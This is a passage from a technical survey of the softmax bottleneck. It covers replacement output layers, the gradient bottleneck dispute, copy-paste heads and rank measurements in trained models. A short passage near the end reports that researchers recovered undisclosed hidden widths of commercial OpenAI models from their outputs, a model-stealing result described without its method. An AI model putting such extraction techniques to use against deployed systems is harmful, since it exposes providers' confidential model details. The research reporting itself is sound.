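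An increasing function changes the probabilities of the tokens but never their order. In the four-token model, whenever king and woman have equal logits, the parallelogram gives queen or man a logit at least as high. An increasing f preserves this order, so queen or man is at least as probable as king and woman, which can therefore have at most a third each, whatever f the model learns. The mixture of softmaxes gave them almost half each. An increasing function also cannot make a token the most probable if its logit can never be the highest.

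### Gates for each token and extra hidden states

Two later designs kept several hidden vectors per context and tried to use them better. Mixtape, which Zhilin Yang and three co-authors proposed in 2019 as a more efficient successor to the mixture, averages logits instead of probabilities but gives each token its own weights:

zᵢ = Σₖ πᵢₖ (uᵢ · hₖ)

Because the weights πᵢₖ differ between tokens, the hidden vectors cannot be combined into one, as they can in a mixture of contexts. If the hidden vectors are (4, 4) and (−4, −4), king, with unembedding vector (2, 1), has logits of 12 and −12, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give it a final logit of 4. Woman, with unembedding vector (0, −1), has logits of −4 and 4, so it also reaches 4 by putting all its weight on the second hidden vector. Equal weights give queen and man final logits of 0. One softmax over these four logits gives king and woman probabilities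 of 49 percent each. This method saves computation by normalising once instead of K times, but it needs a set of weights for each token in each context.

Chang and McCallum addressed the fact that all K hidden vectors come from the same g. As Chang and colleagues describe the layer, it first builds a longer input,

q = g ⊕ GELU(L(nearby hidden states))

where ⊕ joins two vectors end to end, L is a linear map and GELU is a smooth nonlinear function. In GPT-2 the nearby hidden states are those of the last three layers at the last three positions. The layer then computes its K hidden vectors from q, which gives them more room to vary independently.

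Chang and colleagues continued training GPT-2 with several output layers and measured perplexity on OpenWebText (web pages) and Wikipedia, along with the time to process a batch in milliseconds:

| Output layer | Small, web | Small, Wikipedia | Small, time | Medium, web | Medium, Wikipedia | Medium, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.96 | 24.28 | 82.9 | 15.81 | 20.12 | 207.8 |
| Softmax, longer input | 18.74 | 24.08 | 85.6 | 15.71 | 20.07 | 213.8 |
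| Mixture | 18.97 | 24.10 | 130.2 | 15.71 | 19.95 | 262.9 |
| Mixture, longer input | 18.68 | 23.82 | 133.2 | 15.61 | 19.86 | 268.2 |

The full multi-state layer lowered perplexity by 1.3 to 1.9 percent, but took 61 percent more time in the small model and 29 percent more in the medium one. On web text in the small model, most of the gain came from the longer input, which does not change the rank limit, and the plain mixture gave no improvement. These figures may understate the benefit because GPT-2's blocks had already adapted to a single softmax before the experiment.

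A faster variant computes all logits with one hidden vector and then recomputes those of the 20 most likely tokens with another. With the longer input, it matched the multi-state mixture's perplexity on web text (18.67) and took 90.4 milliseconds, but it did worse on Wikipedia (24.03). The parallelogram still limits this variant. The first vector cannot rank both king and woman above queen and man, so queen or man often lands in the top 20 too, and the second vector then has the same limitation. Layers that copy words from the context do better still, but the reason has more to do with training than with rank.

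### The dispute over rank and perplexity

Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021), in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, retrained the softmax baseline and three of the replacements on Penn Treebank. They used the same training schedule for every model and trained each one 11 times with different random starts. In the table, a gain is the baseline's test perplexity minus the replacement's, so positive numbers are improvements.

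| Output layer | Rank, original paper | Rank, replication | Gain, original paper | Gain, replication | Mean gain over 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigsoftmax | 4,640 | 4,979 | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Learned function | not given | 580 | 1.11 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,980 | 9,979 | 2.88 | 1.28 | 2.17 |

The baseline had a rank of 402. Sigsoftmax raised the rank more than tenfold with essentially no gain in performance. The learned function gave a small gain, though it barely raised the rank. These gains were smaller than those originally reported, partly because Parthiban's team changed the optimiser's schedule, which improved the baseline too.

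To vary rank more systematically, they defined a family of functions that includes both softmax and sigsoftmax. Each member leaves logits above a threshold almost unchanged and stretches those below it by a chosen factor. Across a grid of thresholds and factors, the correlation between rank and test performance was about 0.5 on both data sets. It fell to 0.24 on Penn Treebank and 0.21 on WikiText-2 when they kept only models within one point of perplexity of each other. I would not put much weight on the lower figures, since restricting the range of one variable usually weakens a correlation. The direct comparison is more informative. A member of the family with a rank of 8,904 had a perplexity of 57.00, against 57.08 for the softmax, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26).

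They also offered other explanations for the gains that did occur. They froze the learned function's slopes at their random starting values and trained everything else. Perplexity on Penn Treebank was 56.82, compared with 56.81 when the slopes were learned. Both versions fitted the training text worse than the softmax did, which suggests that the function acts as a mild regulariser.

Variation between runs could not explain the mixture's mean gain of 2.17, which was far larger. But the usual mixture had a last recurrent layer 620 units wide, against 400 for the softmax, and a smaller batch size. Parthiban and colleagues therefore trained a mixture with widths of 280 and a softmax with widths of 340, which have 17.5 million and 17.6 million weights, and tuned the regularisation of both. The mixture reached a perplexity of 56.39 and the softmax 56.45 (p = 0.62). This smaller softmax also beat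 their original baseline of 24.2 million weights (57.08), so some of the mixture's earlier lead came from poor tuning of the baseline. Yang and colleagues had argued that settings could not explain the gain because a softmax with the mixture's settings did much worse, with a perplexity of 74.86. That result shows only that the settings suit the mixture, not how well a softmax does with settings chosen for it.

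Parthiban's team also raised the rank without adding components, by reducing dropout in a model with 15 softmaxes on WikiText-2, but the test perplexity got worse. Much of the mixture's extra rank comes from very small singular values. On Penn Treebank, 52 singular values account for 99.9 percent of the sum of squares in the softmax table, compared with 81 in the mixture table. Accounting for 99.999 percent requires 306 in the softmax table and 6,428 in the mixture table.

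They conclude that a high rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for good perplexity, and the evidence supports this for these models. The bottleneck could still do harm, because rank is a poor measure of whether a model can produce the distributions that matter. Rank counts the independent ways in which predictions vary, and sigsoftmax can raise it without letting the model give king and woman the two highest probabilities. The equal-size comparison also covers only Penn Treebank, whose training text has fewer than a million tokens. None of the follow-up papers repeated the 1B Word experiment, where the mixture gained most and overfitting was least likely.

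### Output layers in 2025 and 2026

Large models have mostly kept the linear map and the single softmax. The gpt-oss, Qwen and Phi models from the opening section all compute their logits this way. The extra computation is probably one reason. In Qwen3.5 4B, the output matrix takes 636 million multiplications per token. A mixture of 15 softmaxes would need about 9.5 billion, more than twice the number of weights in the model. Hidden widths have also grown from hundreds to thousands since 2017, which raises the rank limit without any new layer.

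Gemma 4's soft cap on the logits is a partial exception. Like the functions that Ganea and colleagues studied, it is increasing and nonlinear, so it removes the strict rank limit without changing the order of the tokens by probability. Unlike those functions, it is bounded.

Some recent designs remove the limit by shrinking the vocabulary. The Byte Latent Transformer (2025) and Bolmo (2026) read and write bytes, which have only 256 possible values, so the hidden width exceeds the vocabulary size, as it did in the 2017 character experiment. Using bytes makes their sequences much longer.

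*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) keeps ordinary tokens but drops the separate vector for each one. It gives each token a signature of H bucket numbers, for example 12, 40 and 56 for "cat", and no two tokens share a whole signature. Each of the H positions has its own table of bucket vectors. The output layer predicts the bucket numbers in turn, starting from the hidden state h and updating it through a small network after each prediction. A token's score is the product of its buckets' probabilities, and normalising the scores over the real vocabulary gives the token probabilities.

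Their aim was to let the vocabulary grow without adding weights, and they extended it from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens that way. The design also loosens the rank limit. If c₁ to c_H are the successive states (with c₁ = h) and eᵢ(w) is the vector of token w's i-th bucket, the log-probability of w is

log p(w) = e₁(w) · c₁ + … + e_H(w) · c_H − log Z

This is an ordinary log-linear layer with Hd dimensions, so the log-probabilities can have rank up to Hd + 1 instead of d + 1. With four hash functions, the limit is about four times as high. As in a mixture, the additional states are nonlinear functions of the original h.

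At one billion weights, the version with four hash functions beat a standard transformer with two extra layers on 8 of 10 benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests the prediction of a passage's last word, it scored 35.3 percent against 30.7. At 100 million weights, it lost to a standard model with four extra layers on 7 of the 10. The advantage is less consistent across sizes than Xue and colleagues say, at least against baselines with extra layers. The benchmarks also don't show whether the gains at one billion weights come from a higher rank, the shared bucket vectors or the additional processing in the output layer.

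### Log-odds in a mixture

A mixture of softmaxes gives up the simple formula for log-odds. The log-odds of token i over token j are

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = log Σₖ πₖ exp(uᵢ · hₖ) / Zₖ − log Σₖ πₖ exp(uⱼ · hₖ) / Zₖ

With one component, the log-odds between tokens i and j are (uᵢ − uⱼ) · h, because the weight and the normaliser cancel. With two or more, the normalisers are inside the sums over components and do not cancel, so the log-odds depend on every token in the vocabulary.

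In the four-token model, the unembedding differences king minus queen and man minus woman are both (0, 2), so a single softmax always gives the two pairs equal log-odds. In the mixture of the softmaxes for (4, 4) and (−4, −4), the log-odds are 7.3 for king over queen and −7.3 for man over woman. The mixture strongly favors the male word in one pair and the female word in the other, so no single number along the gender direction can describe both.

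Mixtures also make steering less predictable. Adding (0, −1) to both hidden vectors of the mixture lowers the log-odds of king over queen by 1.43 and those of man over woman by 0.57, whereas in a single softmax both fall by 2. In a real mixture the intervention would usually act on g, which passes through the tanh functions and also sets the weights πₖ, so the effect would vary even more between contexts.

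The chain rule identifies the source of the difference. Let rᵢₖ be the share of token i's probability that comes from component k, and μₖ the mean unembedding vector under that component. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to hₖ is

rᵢₖ (uᵢ − μₖ) − rⱼₖ (uⱼ − μₖ)

μₖ cancels, leaving a multiple of uᵢ − uⱼ, only when both tokens get the same share of their probability from the component. The earlier interpretation also holds approximately if a single component supplies nearly all the probability of both tokens. Neither condition holds in the example, where king gets almost all of its probability from the first component and queen gets half from each.

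Applying a nonlinear function to the logits also disrupts the log-linear structure, but to a lesser degree. Under sigsoftmax the log-odds are f(zᵢ) − f(zⱼ), which depends on the size of the logits as well as their difference. At h = (1, 0.5), f turns the logits of king, queen, man and woman from 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 into 2.42, 1.30, 0.03 and −1.47. The log-odds are therefore 1.12 for king over queen and 1.50 for man over woman, whereas a softmax gives 1 for both. In MultiHashFormer the log-odds are still linear, but in all H states together, and the transformer blocks produce only the first of these.

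## Experiments on training through a narrow output layer

Researchers designed the replacement layers to widen the set of distributions a model can output. In March 2026, Godey and Artzi argued that a narrow output layer also slows learning, even where the model could output the right distribution. They call this the gradient bottleneck, because it arises when training sends the error back through the output layer to the blocks.

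### How the error reaches the blocks

Training lowers the loss by moving each weight against its gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as the weight rises. Backpropagation computes these gradients layer by layer, starting from the output. For a single prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − q, where q is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The output layer turns these V numbers into d numbers for the hidden state:

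gradient for h = Uᵀ(p − q)

Updates to the blocks depend on the error only through this shorter vector.

In the four-token model at h = (1, 0.5), suppose king comes next. The loss gradient with respect to the logits is then (−0.356, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032) for king, queen, man and woman. A step against this gradient would raise king's logit and lower the other three. Multiplying the gradient by Uᵀ gives (−0.24, −0.54), the negative gradient of king's log-probability with respect to h.

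The logit gradient is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The first is a combination of the two columns of U and equals (−0.194, 0.075, −0.134, 0.134). Uᵀ maps the second to zero, so it has no effect on the hidden state. A step against the first part still raises king's logit and lowers queen's, but it raises man's logit instead of lowering it, because man and king share the male coordinate.

### Why a training step cannot follow the logit gradient

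Godey and Artzi compare an actual training step with the one that would lower the loss fastest if every logit in the table were free to move on its own. Suppose a step changes the hidden states from H to H + ΔH and the output matrix from U to U + ΔU. The logits then change by

ΔL = H ΔUᵀ + ΔH (U + ΔU)ᵀ

Each product passes through only d dimensions, so it has rank at most d, and the whole change has rank at most 2d. This holds for any step size and any optimiser. For gpt-oss the limit is 5,760, far below the vocabulary size V.

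The logit gradient usually has a much higher rank. Its row for context c is p − q for that context, multiplied by how often the context occurs. Each row sums to zero, so the rank is at most V − 1. Godey and Artzi show that the rank comes close to this limit by using contexts that have only one continuation in the training text, as "down to" might always precede "earth". For m such contexts with m different continuations, the columns for those m tokens form a square matrix. Each of its rows has one negative entry, p − 1, for its own continuation, and positive entries elsewhere.

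If m is less than V, the positive entries in each row sum to less than 1 − p, because the dropped columns also had some probability. A matrix is invertible if each diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the rank is at least m. If m equals V, each row sums to zero and the rank is V − 1.

Godey and Artzi also prove a result for mini-batches, the small samples of text used in each training step, that assumes the model is close to convergence. The first proof seems to cover most batches without that assumption, because they found that nearly all contexts in a batch of web text occur only once and so have a single continuation there. On Pythia, a family of open research models, the measured rank of the logit gradient rose quickly with batch size and approached V.

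For the gradient, as for the log-probabilities, a high exact rank does not determine how much a low-rank approximation misses. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70 percent of the gradient, although reaching 99.9 percent took up to 30,000. The model's width is 2,048, so a step can have rank up to 4,096, which could in principle capture most of the gradient. The theory shows that some of the gradient is inevitably lost, and Godey and Artzi measure how much.

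Changing the output function, for example to a mixture of softmaxes, does not remove the limit. Any function that computes the logits from d numbers has a derivative matrix with only d columns, so backpropagation still reduces the error for each context to d numbers.

### Eight models that differ in one layer

To measure the effect on real training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters, each with six layers, a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152. They replaced the output matrix with the product of a 49,152 × r matrix and an r × 4,096 matrix, which has rank at most r. They varied r from 32 to 4,096 and trained each model on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text.

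The validation loss was lower for every increase in r. The model with r = 4,096 needed only 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with r = 32 had after 11 billion, a 16-fold difference. Scores at the end of training also improved:

| Rank of the output layer | Average accuracy on six benchmarks (%) | LAMBADA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.03 | 406.56 |
| 64 | 45.18 | 129.72 |
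| 128 | 46.27 | 73.17 |
| 256 | 49.07 | 47.94 |
| 512 | 49.23 | 43.29 |
| 1,024 | 50.37 | 38.06 |
| 2,048 | 50.51 | 37.58 |
| 4,096 | 50.77 | 37.27 |

Most of the gain came at ranks far below the widths of current models. From r = 2,048 to r = 4,096, the average rose by 0.26 points, and the weighted average that Godey and Artzi cite rose by 0.55. After 5 billion tokens, the model with r = 2,048 was slightly ahead on both averages. The 16-fold figure therefore comes from an extreme comparison, and a realistic width seems to reduce performance much less.

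The design also has a confound, because the logits of the model with r = 32 have rank at most 32, so it can output far fewer distributions. In *Gradient Bottleneck*, the model card for these checkpoints, Godey and Artzi nevertheless attribute any gap between the models to the gradient bottleneck alone. The proof that two dimensions suffice for the top token does not remove the confound, because the loss depends on the probabilities of all the tokens that occur.

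### A language of one repeated symbol

Godey and Artzi's second experiment uses a task whose solution a narrow output layer can easily represent. In their synthetic language, SpamLang, each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times, so the next token is certain after the first position. With 131,072 random unembedding vectors of length 1 in 576 dimensions, a hidden state of length about 17 can give the right token 99 percent probability.

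They trained versions of a model with a width of 576 and 106 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Larger vocabularies made training slower and more sensitive to the learning rate, and at the largest sizes the model did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. Sharing the input and output matrices made little difference. Given one symbol to continue, the trained model with a vocabulary of 16,384 repeated it correctly. The model with 32,768 symbols mixed in wrong ones, and the model with 131,072 almost never produced the right one.

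Godey and Artzi stress that each symbol occurs about 300 times even in the largest vocabulary. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that these occurrences are not independent, because all 64 positions of a sequence train the model on the same symbol. The number of separate training sequences per symbol falls in inverse proportion to vocabulary size, from about 625 at 1,024 symbols to about 39 at 16,384 and only about 4.9 at the largest size.

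Murugan tested the point on a simpler task, a fixed random mapping from each symbol to another, using a model with only an embedding and a linear output layer. With four draws per symbol, sequences of length 1 and length 64 gave the same loss, 4.4455, although the longer ones contained 64 times as many tokens. In a second test with 128 tokens per symbol, accuracy was 100 percent when the tokens came from 128 separate draws and 26.6 percent when they came from two.

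This does not prove that too few examples caused the failures in SpamLang, because a transformer can produce different hidden states at different positions of a repeated sequence, whereas in Murugan's model the positions are exact copies. But experiments on SpamLang cannot separate the two causes unless the number of sequences grows with the vocabulary.

### What a loss of 95 to 99 percent means

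Godey and Artzi also measured the logit gradient in trained models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. They split it into the part that the output layer passes on and the part that it zeroes out. The zeroed part had 95 to 99 percent of the full gradient's length.

The lost and surviving parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so their lengths follow Pythagoras' theorem and the percentages do not add up to 100. If the lost part has 95 percent of the full gradient's length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31 percent. If the lost part has 99 percent, the surviving part has 14 percent. Murugan's paraphrase, that the return path retains only 1 to 5 percent of the norm, is therefore wrong. The surviving share of the length is also the cosine between the surviving part and the full gradient, and Godey and Artzi's measured cosines, mostly 0.1 to 0.3, agree with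 this calculation.

A random output layer would lose this much too. A random subspace of d dimensions keeps on average a fraction d / V of a vector's squared length. With d = 4,096 and V = 128,000, that is 3.2 percent, so the cosine between the vector and the part kept is about 0.18, and the lost part has about 98 percent of the original length. In the model card, Godey and Artzi report that trained output layers behave like random ones in this respect. The measurements stayed nearly constant throughout the training of OLMo 2 1B.

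Part of this result follows from the rank of the output matrix alone. When the model is badly wrong and spreads its probability thinly, the logit gradient is close to −1 for the observed token and 0 for all others. For such a vector, the surviving share of the squared length, averaged over all V possible tokens, is exactly d / V for any output matrix of rank d, because the shares are the diagonal entries of a projection matrix and add up to its rank. An output layer can therefore preserve more for some tokens only by preserving less for others. It could do better on typical text by favouring frequent tokens, and the Pythia measurements suggest that there is room for this.

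For a fixed output layer, no change to the hidden state h could use the lost part of the gradient to lower the loss. Any change to h moves the logits along the columns of U, and the lost part is perpendicular to all of them. Backpropagation still gives the blocks the exact gradient of the loss with respect to h, so Godey and Artzi's description of a destroyed training signal is too strong.

Matching the full logit gradient might not be desirable either. The gradient is the best direction if each context's logits can move independently, as in a lookup table. But nearly all contexts in web text are unique, so such a table would learn almost nothing about new contexts. A language model generalises because many contexts and tokens share weights.

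Godey and Artzi show how this sharing spreads the error across tokens. In "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907", the projected gradient for "Wayne" in GPT-2 models also favours "Rooney", "Bruce", "Arkham" and "Detroit". For "May", it favours other months, but also "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem". They call much of this distortion noise, but "interference" seems a better word because the changes follow from how the trained unembedding vectors overlap, just as raising king also raised man in the toy model.

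Such interference could still slow training, because updates on later examples have to undo the unwanted changes. Godey and Artzi compared steps of equal length in logit space. Steps produced by updating the hidden states lowered the loss by orders of magnitude less than steps along the logit gradient, and the gap narrowed as d grew. The logit gradient is by definition the steepest direction, so a restricted step has to do worse for a small enough step length. The comparison shows how much less the restricted steps lower the loss for the same size of change in the logits, but it does not show how much faster a real model could train without the restriction.

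### Cutting only the return path

Murugan separated the forward and backward effects of a low-rank output layer. In one condition, the model computed its logits with the full layer and updated that layer normally, but a low-rank approximation of U carried the gradient back to the hidden state. He rescaled this gradient to its usual size, so that only its direction changed. In the other condition, he made the output layer itself low-rank, as Godey and Artzi had done. He used two small models trained on WikiText-2, with learning rates tuned separately for each condition and five random seeds:

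| Model | Rank kept | Increase in loss, return path only | Increase in loss, low-rank layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, d = 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes, d = 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes, d = 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 8,192 tokens, d = 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Cutting the return path did harm, but the low-rank layer did more harm in every case. In the larger model, cutting the return path accounted for about a third of the total increase, if the effects add up. The estimate for the return path alone is also uncertain. Without the seed that Murugan used to choose learning rates, its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.005 to 0.111.

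The return-path condition differs in kind from the natural bottleneck because it deletes directions that the blocks could have used, so they receive a wrong gradient, whereas the natural gradient is exact. Its results indicate that the large gaps between the 2B models probably have a substantial forward component. However, Murugan's larger model had only 2.26 million parameters, so the proportions may not carry over.

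The part of the logit gradient that never reaches h still trains the output matrix U, whose gradient is (p − q)hᵀ. When Murugan removed this part from the update to U, the byte model's loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, a larger increase than in any of his other tests on that model. This part also affects the blocks indirectly, because changing U changes which errors can reach h on later examples.

He also raised the number of output classes in a byte model of width 32 from 256 to 4,096 by adding classes that are never correct. The loss barely changed (2.259 and 2.264). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model quickly learns to give impossible classes almost no probability, after which they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. In a separate analysis of 894 checkpoints, the share of the gradient that survived the output layer did not reliably predict how fast a model learned.

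Attempts to send back a better signal have failed so far. Godey and Artzi tried pushing U towards orthogonal columns, penalising the mismatch between the logit update and the logit gradient, and using feedback alignment, which returns the error through a fixed random matrix instead of Uᵀ. All three slowed convergence. Murugan tried random and adaptive return matrices, extra routes into earlier layers and additional losses at intermediate layers. None reliably beat ordinary backpropagation with a well-tuned learning rate. The lost part may be of little use to the blocks, or researchers may not yet have found the right way to use it.

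### Copy-Paste Language Models

In October 2026, the same two researchers proposed a remedy that keeps the ordinary output layer. *Copy-Paste Language Models* adds a second output head that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the context. About 60 percent of the tokens in their training text also appear in the preceding 4,000 tokens, so the correct token is often available to copy.

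The copying head works like a single attention layer. It multiplies the current hidden state by one matrix to get a query, and the hidden state at each position in the context by another to get a key. A softmax over the inner products of the query with the keys gives each position a weight. A token's copying probability is the sum of the weights at the positions where it occurs, so tokens that are not in the context get zero.

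Two numbers determine how much the copying head counts. The ordinary output layer has one extra entry, a copy token that never appears in text, and its probability c acts as a gate. The copying head has one extra key, called the sink, which lets the model decline to copy after all when no position fits. If the sink's weight is s, the effective gate is λ = c(1 − s), and the final probability of token i is

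pᵢ = (1 − λ) × pᵢ(output layer) + λ × pᵢ(copying head)

Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, with no instructions about when to copy. The head adds 0.5 percent to the parameters of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and slows its training by about 3 percent.

They trained pairs of models, with and without the head, at 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The models used full attention, a sliding window that sees only the last 256 tokens, or a hybrid of the two. The perplexities below are for held-out text from the training source. The figures at 135 million are averages over three seeds, and those at 1.7 billion come from a sample of 100 documents, so only the comparisons within a size are meaningful:

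| Attention | 135M, ordinary | 135M, with copying | 1.7B, ordinary | 1.7B, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.33 | 15.83 | 9.17 | 9.06 |
| Hybrid | 16.37 | 15.84 | 9.20 | 9.06 |
| Sliding window | 16.89 | 16.02 | 9.65 | 9.24 |

Copying lowered perplexity in every pair, and at 135 million parameters the gains were at least 15 times the variation between seeds. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models with copying matched the ordinary models' final loss with 20% fewer tokens under full or hybrid attention, and with half as many under a sliding window. Their average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 0.4 to 0.9 points higher. The largest gains were on LAMBADA, where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage.

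For full attention, the improvement shrank from about 3 percent at 135 million parameters to about 1 percent at 1.7 billion. The gradient bottleneck predicts this decrease, because the width grew from 576 to 2,048 while the vocabulary stayed at 49,152. The gain may also have shrunk because larger models are better at copying without help.

### Whether the gradient path explains the gain

The copying head scores positions in the context instead of tokens in the vocabulary, so its error has far fewer dimensions that can be lost. In the 135-million-parameter model, the ordinary layer lost more than 99 percent of the gradient's length, while the copying head preserved up to 85 percent at early positions. The copying head also solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size up to 512,000, the size at which the ordinary model reached 34 percent accuracy. But the copying head only has to learn one rule,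 to repeat what came before, while the ordinary layer has to learn every symbol separately. Its success therefore fits equally well with Murugan's explanation that each symbol has too few examples.

A more direct intervention blocked the gradient from the copying head to the blocks while the head kept learning. The improvement in loss over the ordinary model fell to about a quarter of its size, from 0.031 to 0.008. The average gate probability c fell from 0.21 to 0.046, so the model largely stopped copying. Similarly, a cache that copies from the context without training the blocks left the perplexity of the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models almost unchanged.

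These results show that the blocks have to adapt to the copying head, but not why. Copying requires hidden states that make good queries and keys, and training the blocks only for the ordinary output layer does little to encourage them. A new head would probably lose much of its benefit when the blocks are trained this way, even if the ordinary gradient were perfect.

The other intervention trained models on bytes. With 257 possible outputs and a width of 576, the ordinary layer can express any distribution and loses none of the logit gradient. The copying head did not lower the loss (0.6918 per byte with it, 0.6908 without), although the model continued to use it. This supports a link between the head's benefit and the narrow output layer, but the experiment cannot separate the limit on expression from the gradient bottleneck because it removes both. Switching to bytes also changes the copying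 task, because a byte is much smaller than a token and the same 2,048 positions hold only about a quarter as much text.

Improvements on tokens that the model does not copy are harder to attribute to a more expressive output layer. The loss was lower even where the gate was almost closed and the ordinary layer made nearly the whole prediction, so the blocks must have learned better hidden states. A richer gradient could be the reason, but the copying head may also have freed parts of the blocks for other work. Models with copying had 4 induction heads (attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote what followed it) on a short test sequence, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

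The final probability is also a mixture, so the copying head changes which distributions the model can express. In Chang and McCallum's sentence about the jester, both "woman" and "king" appear in the context. If λ is 0.9 and the copying head gives each word half its weight, each gets at least 45 percent, even when the unembedding vectors form an exact parallelogram that would otherwise prevent both from exceeding 25 percent. Unlike the components of an ordinary mixture of softmaxes, the copying head does not use the unembedding vectors, so their geometry does not limit the probabilities it can give to words in the context.

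If neither of two tokens appears in the context, their ordinary probabilities are both multiplied by 1 − λ. This factor cancels in the ratio, so the log-odds are still linear in h. If either token does appear, its copying probability enters the ratio, and the log-odds also depend on the hidden states at earlier positions.

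## Measurements of rank and missed probabilities in trained models

Measurements of trained models match the predicted rank limit. Finlayson and colleagues collected next-token distributions from Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024. For every model, the singular values of the centred log-probabilities dropped almost to zero exactly at the model's width. Commercial models show the same drop, which reveals widths that their developers had not published. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true width was 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only raise the measured rank and developers usually choose powers of two. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and recovered the exact width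 of gpt-3.5-turbo.

These measurements cannot show whether the limit is harmful. The output matrix has only d columns, so the drop would occur at the same place even if the true log-probabilities of a language had a rank of 10. Testing for harm requires comparing the model's predictions with text.

### Small models that get worse late in training

An early attempt at such evidence came from Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?* They studied the Pythia models, whose developers trained every size on about 300 billion tokens and released many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). On 50,000 tokens from the training data, the loss of the models with up to 410 million parameters fell, reached a minimum and then rose again. The model with 160 million parameters also got worse on standard benchmarks:

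| Pythia-160M | Checkpoint with the lowest loss | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| WikiText, perplexity | 30.47 | 33.4 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy (%) | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| StoryCloze, accuracy (%) | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| SciQ, accuracy (%) | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| ARC-easy, accuracy (%) | 46.5 | 43.2 |

Godey and his co-authors also used the larger models to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. The final checkpoints of the small models were on average 8 percent worse than the formula predicted.

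As the loss rose, the hidden states of different contexts came to point in similar directions in the models with 160 million parameters or fewer. The singular values of the output matrix had been growing more equal during training, but around the same time one abruptly became much larger than the rest. Godey and colleagues concluded that the softmax bottleneck could explain the drop in performance.

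To find out how much rank matters, they froze the blocks of several Pythia models and of Llama-7B and trained new output layers of limited rank on 150 million tokens. Perplexity got noticeably worse only when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. The frozen hidden states came from models trained with a full-rank layer, so this threshold applies to reducing the rank of an existing output layer. A model trained with a low-rank layer from the start could arrange its hidden states differently. Still, when Godey and Artzi later trained whole models with low-rank output layers, most of the accuracy gained by increasing the rank was also reached by a rank of about 1,000.

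A limit on expressible distributions can explain why a small model's loss stops falling, but not, by itself, why the loss rises. The limit is the same at every checkpoint, so the weights that gave the lowest loss remain possible, and something in training must have moved the model away from them. The narrow layer could contribute by making training harder, an idea Nathan Godey later developed with Artzi as the gradient bottleneck.

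Width alone does not determine whether a model's last-layer hidden states are similar across contexts. Pythia-160M, the smallest GPT-2 and OPT-125M all have a width of 768, but only the first two show this similarity. Godey and colleagues name the small number of models as their main limitation, since only Pythia offered enough checkpoints at these sizes, and they do not claim that all small models get worse in this way. They suggested training small models with more expressive output layers. The copying head described in the previous section is one such layer, and it lowered the perplexity of a 135-million-parameter model by about 3 percent.

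### Why the rank of a table of probabilities can mislead

Godey and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions a model needs to represent the next-token probabilities of real text. They counted which tokens follow each four-token context in film reviews, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, the large text collection used to train the Pythia models. Each context gave one row of a matrix of next-token probabilities. The best approximation of rank 1,000 to 2,000 halved the error, but the error became negligible only at ranks of 10,000 to 15,000, far above the width of any current model in the opening section's table.

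The 5-gram counts are weaker evidence for the high-rank hypothesis than they appear, because the table holds probabilities, whereas the softmax bottleneck limits the rank of log-probabilities. Take 10,000 contexts, each with a different next token that is certain to follow. The table of probabilities is then the identity matrix, and halving the error takes a rank of 7,500. Yet a layer a few hundred dimensions wide can produce these predictions to within a percent or so, as the example of repeated symbols in the previous section showed. The counts therefore can't be used to estimate how wide an output layer needs to be.

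### A rank-2,560 table fitted to the training text

Izzo avoided this problem by fitting logits and measuring the error after the softmax. The Pythia models are suitable for this because their training text is public. Izzo could use an index of the whole text to compute the empirical next-token distribution after any string of tokens in it.

Izzo grouped strings by length (from 1 to 64 tokens) and by how often they occur in the text, then drew about equally from each group that had enough strings. A random sample of contexts would have been of little use, because the Pythia models read windows of 2,048 tokens and almost any string of 20 tokens or more occurs only once, so only one next token is observed after it. The final sample had 83,963 contexts, half of which occur more than 3,573 times.

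Izzo measured disagreement by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they share no token. In a fifth of the contexts, a trained model matched the counts almost perfectly, with a distance of at most 0.0056. In a smaller group of contexts, the distance was close to 1, and this group remained with more training or larger models.

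Izzo removed the rest of the model to find out how much of this disagreement the output layer makes unavoidable. Each context had its own vector of 2,560 numbers, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and each token had an unembedding vector of the same length. Gradient descent then adjusted all the vectors to minimise the cross-entropy between the softmax of their inner products and the counts. No network had to produce the context vectors, so the only remaining constraint was the rank of the logit table.

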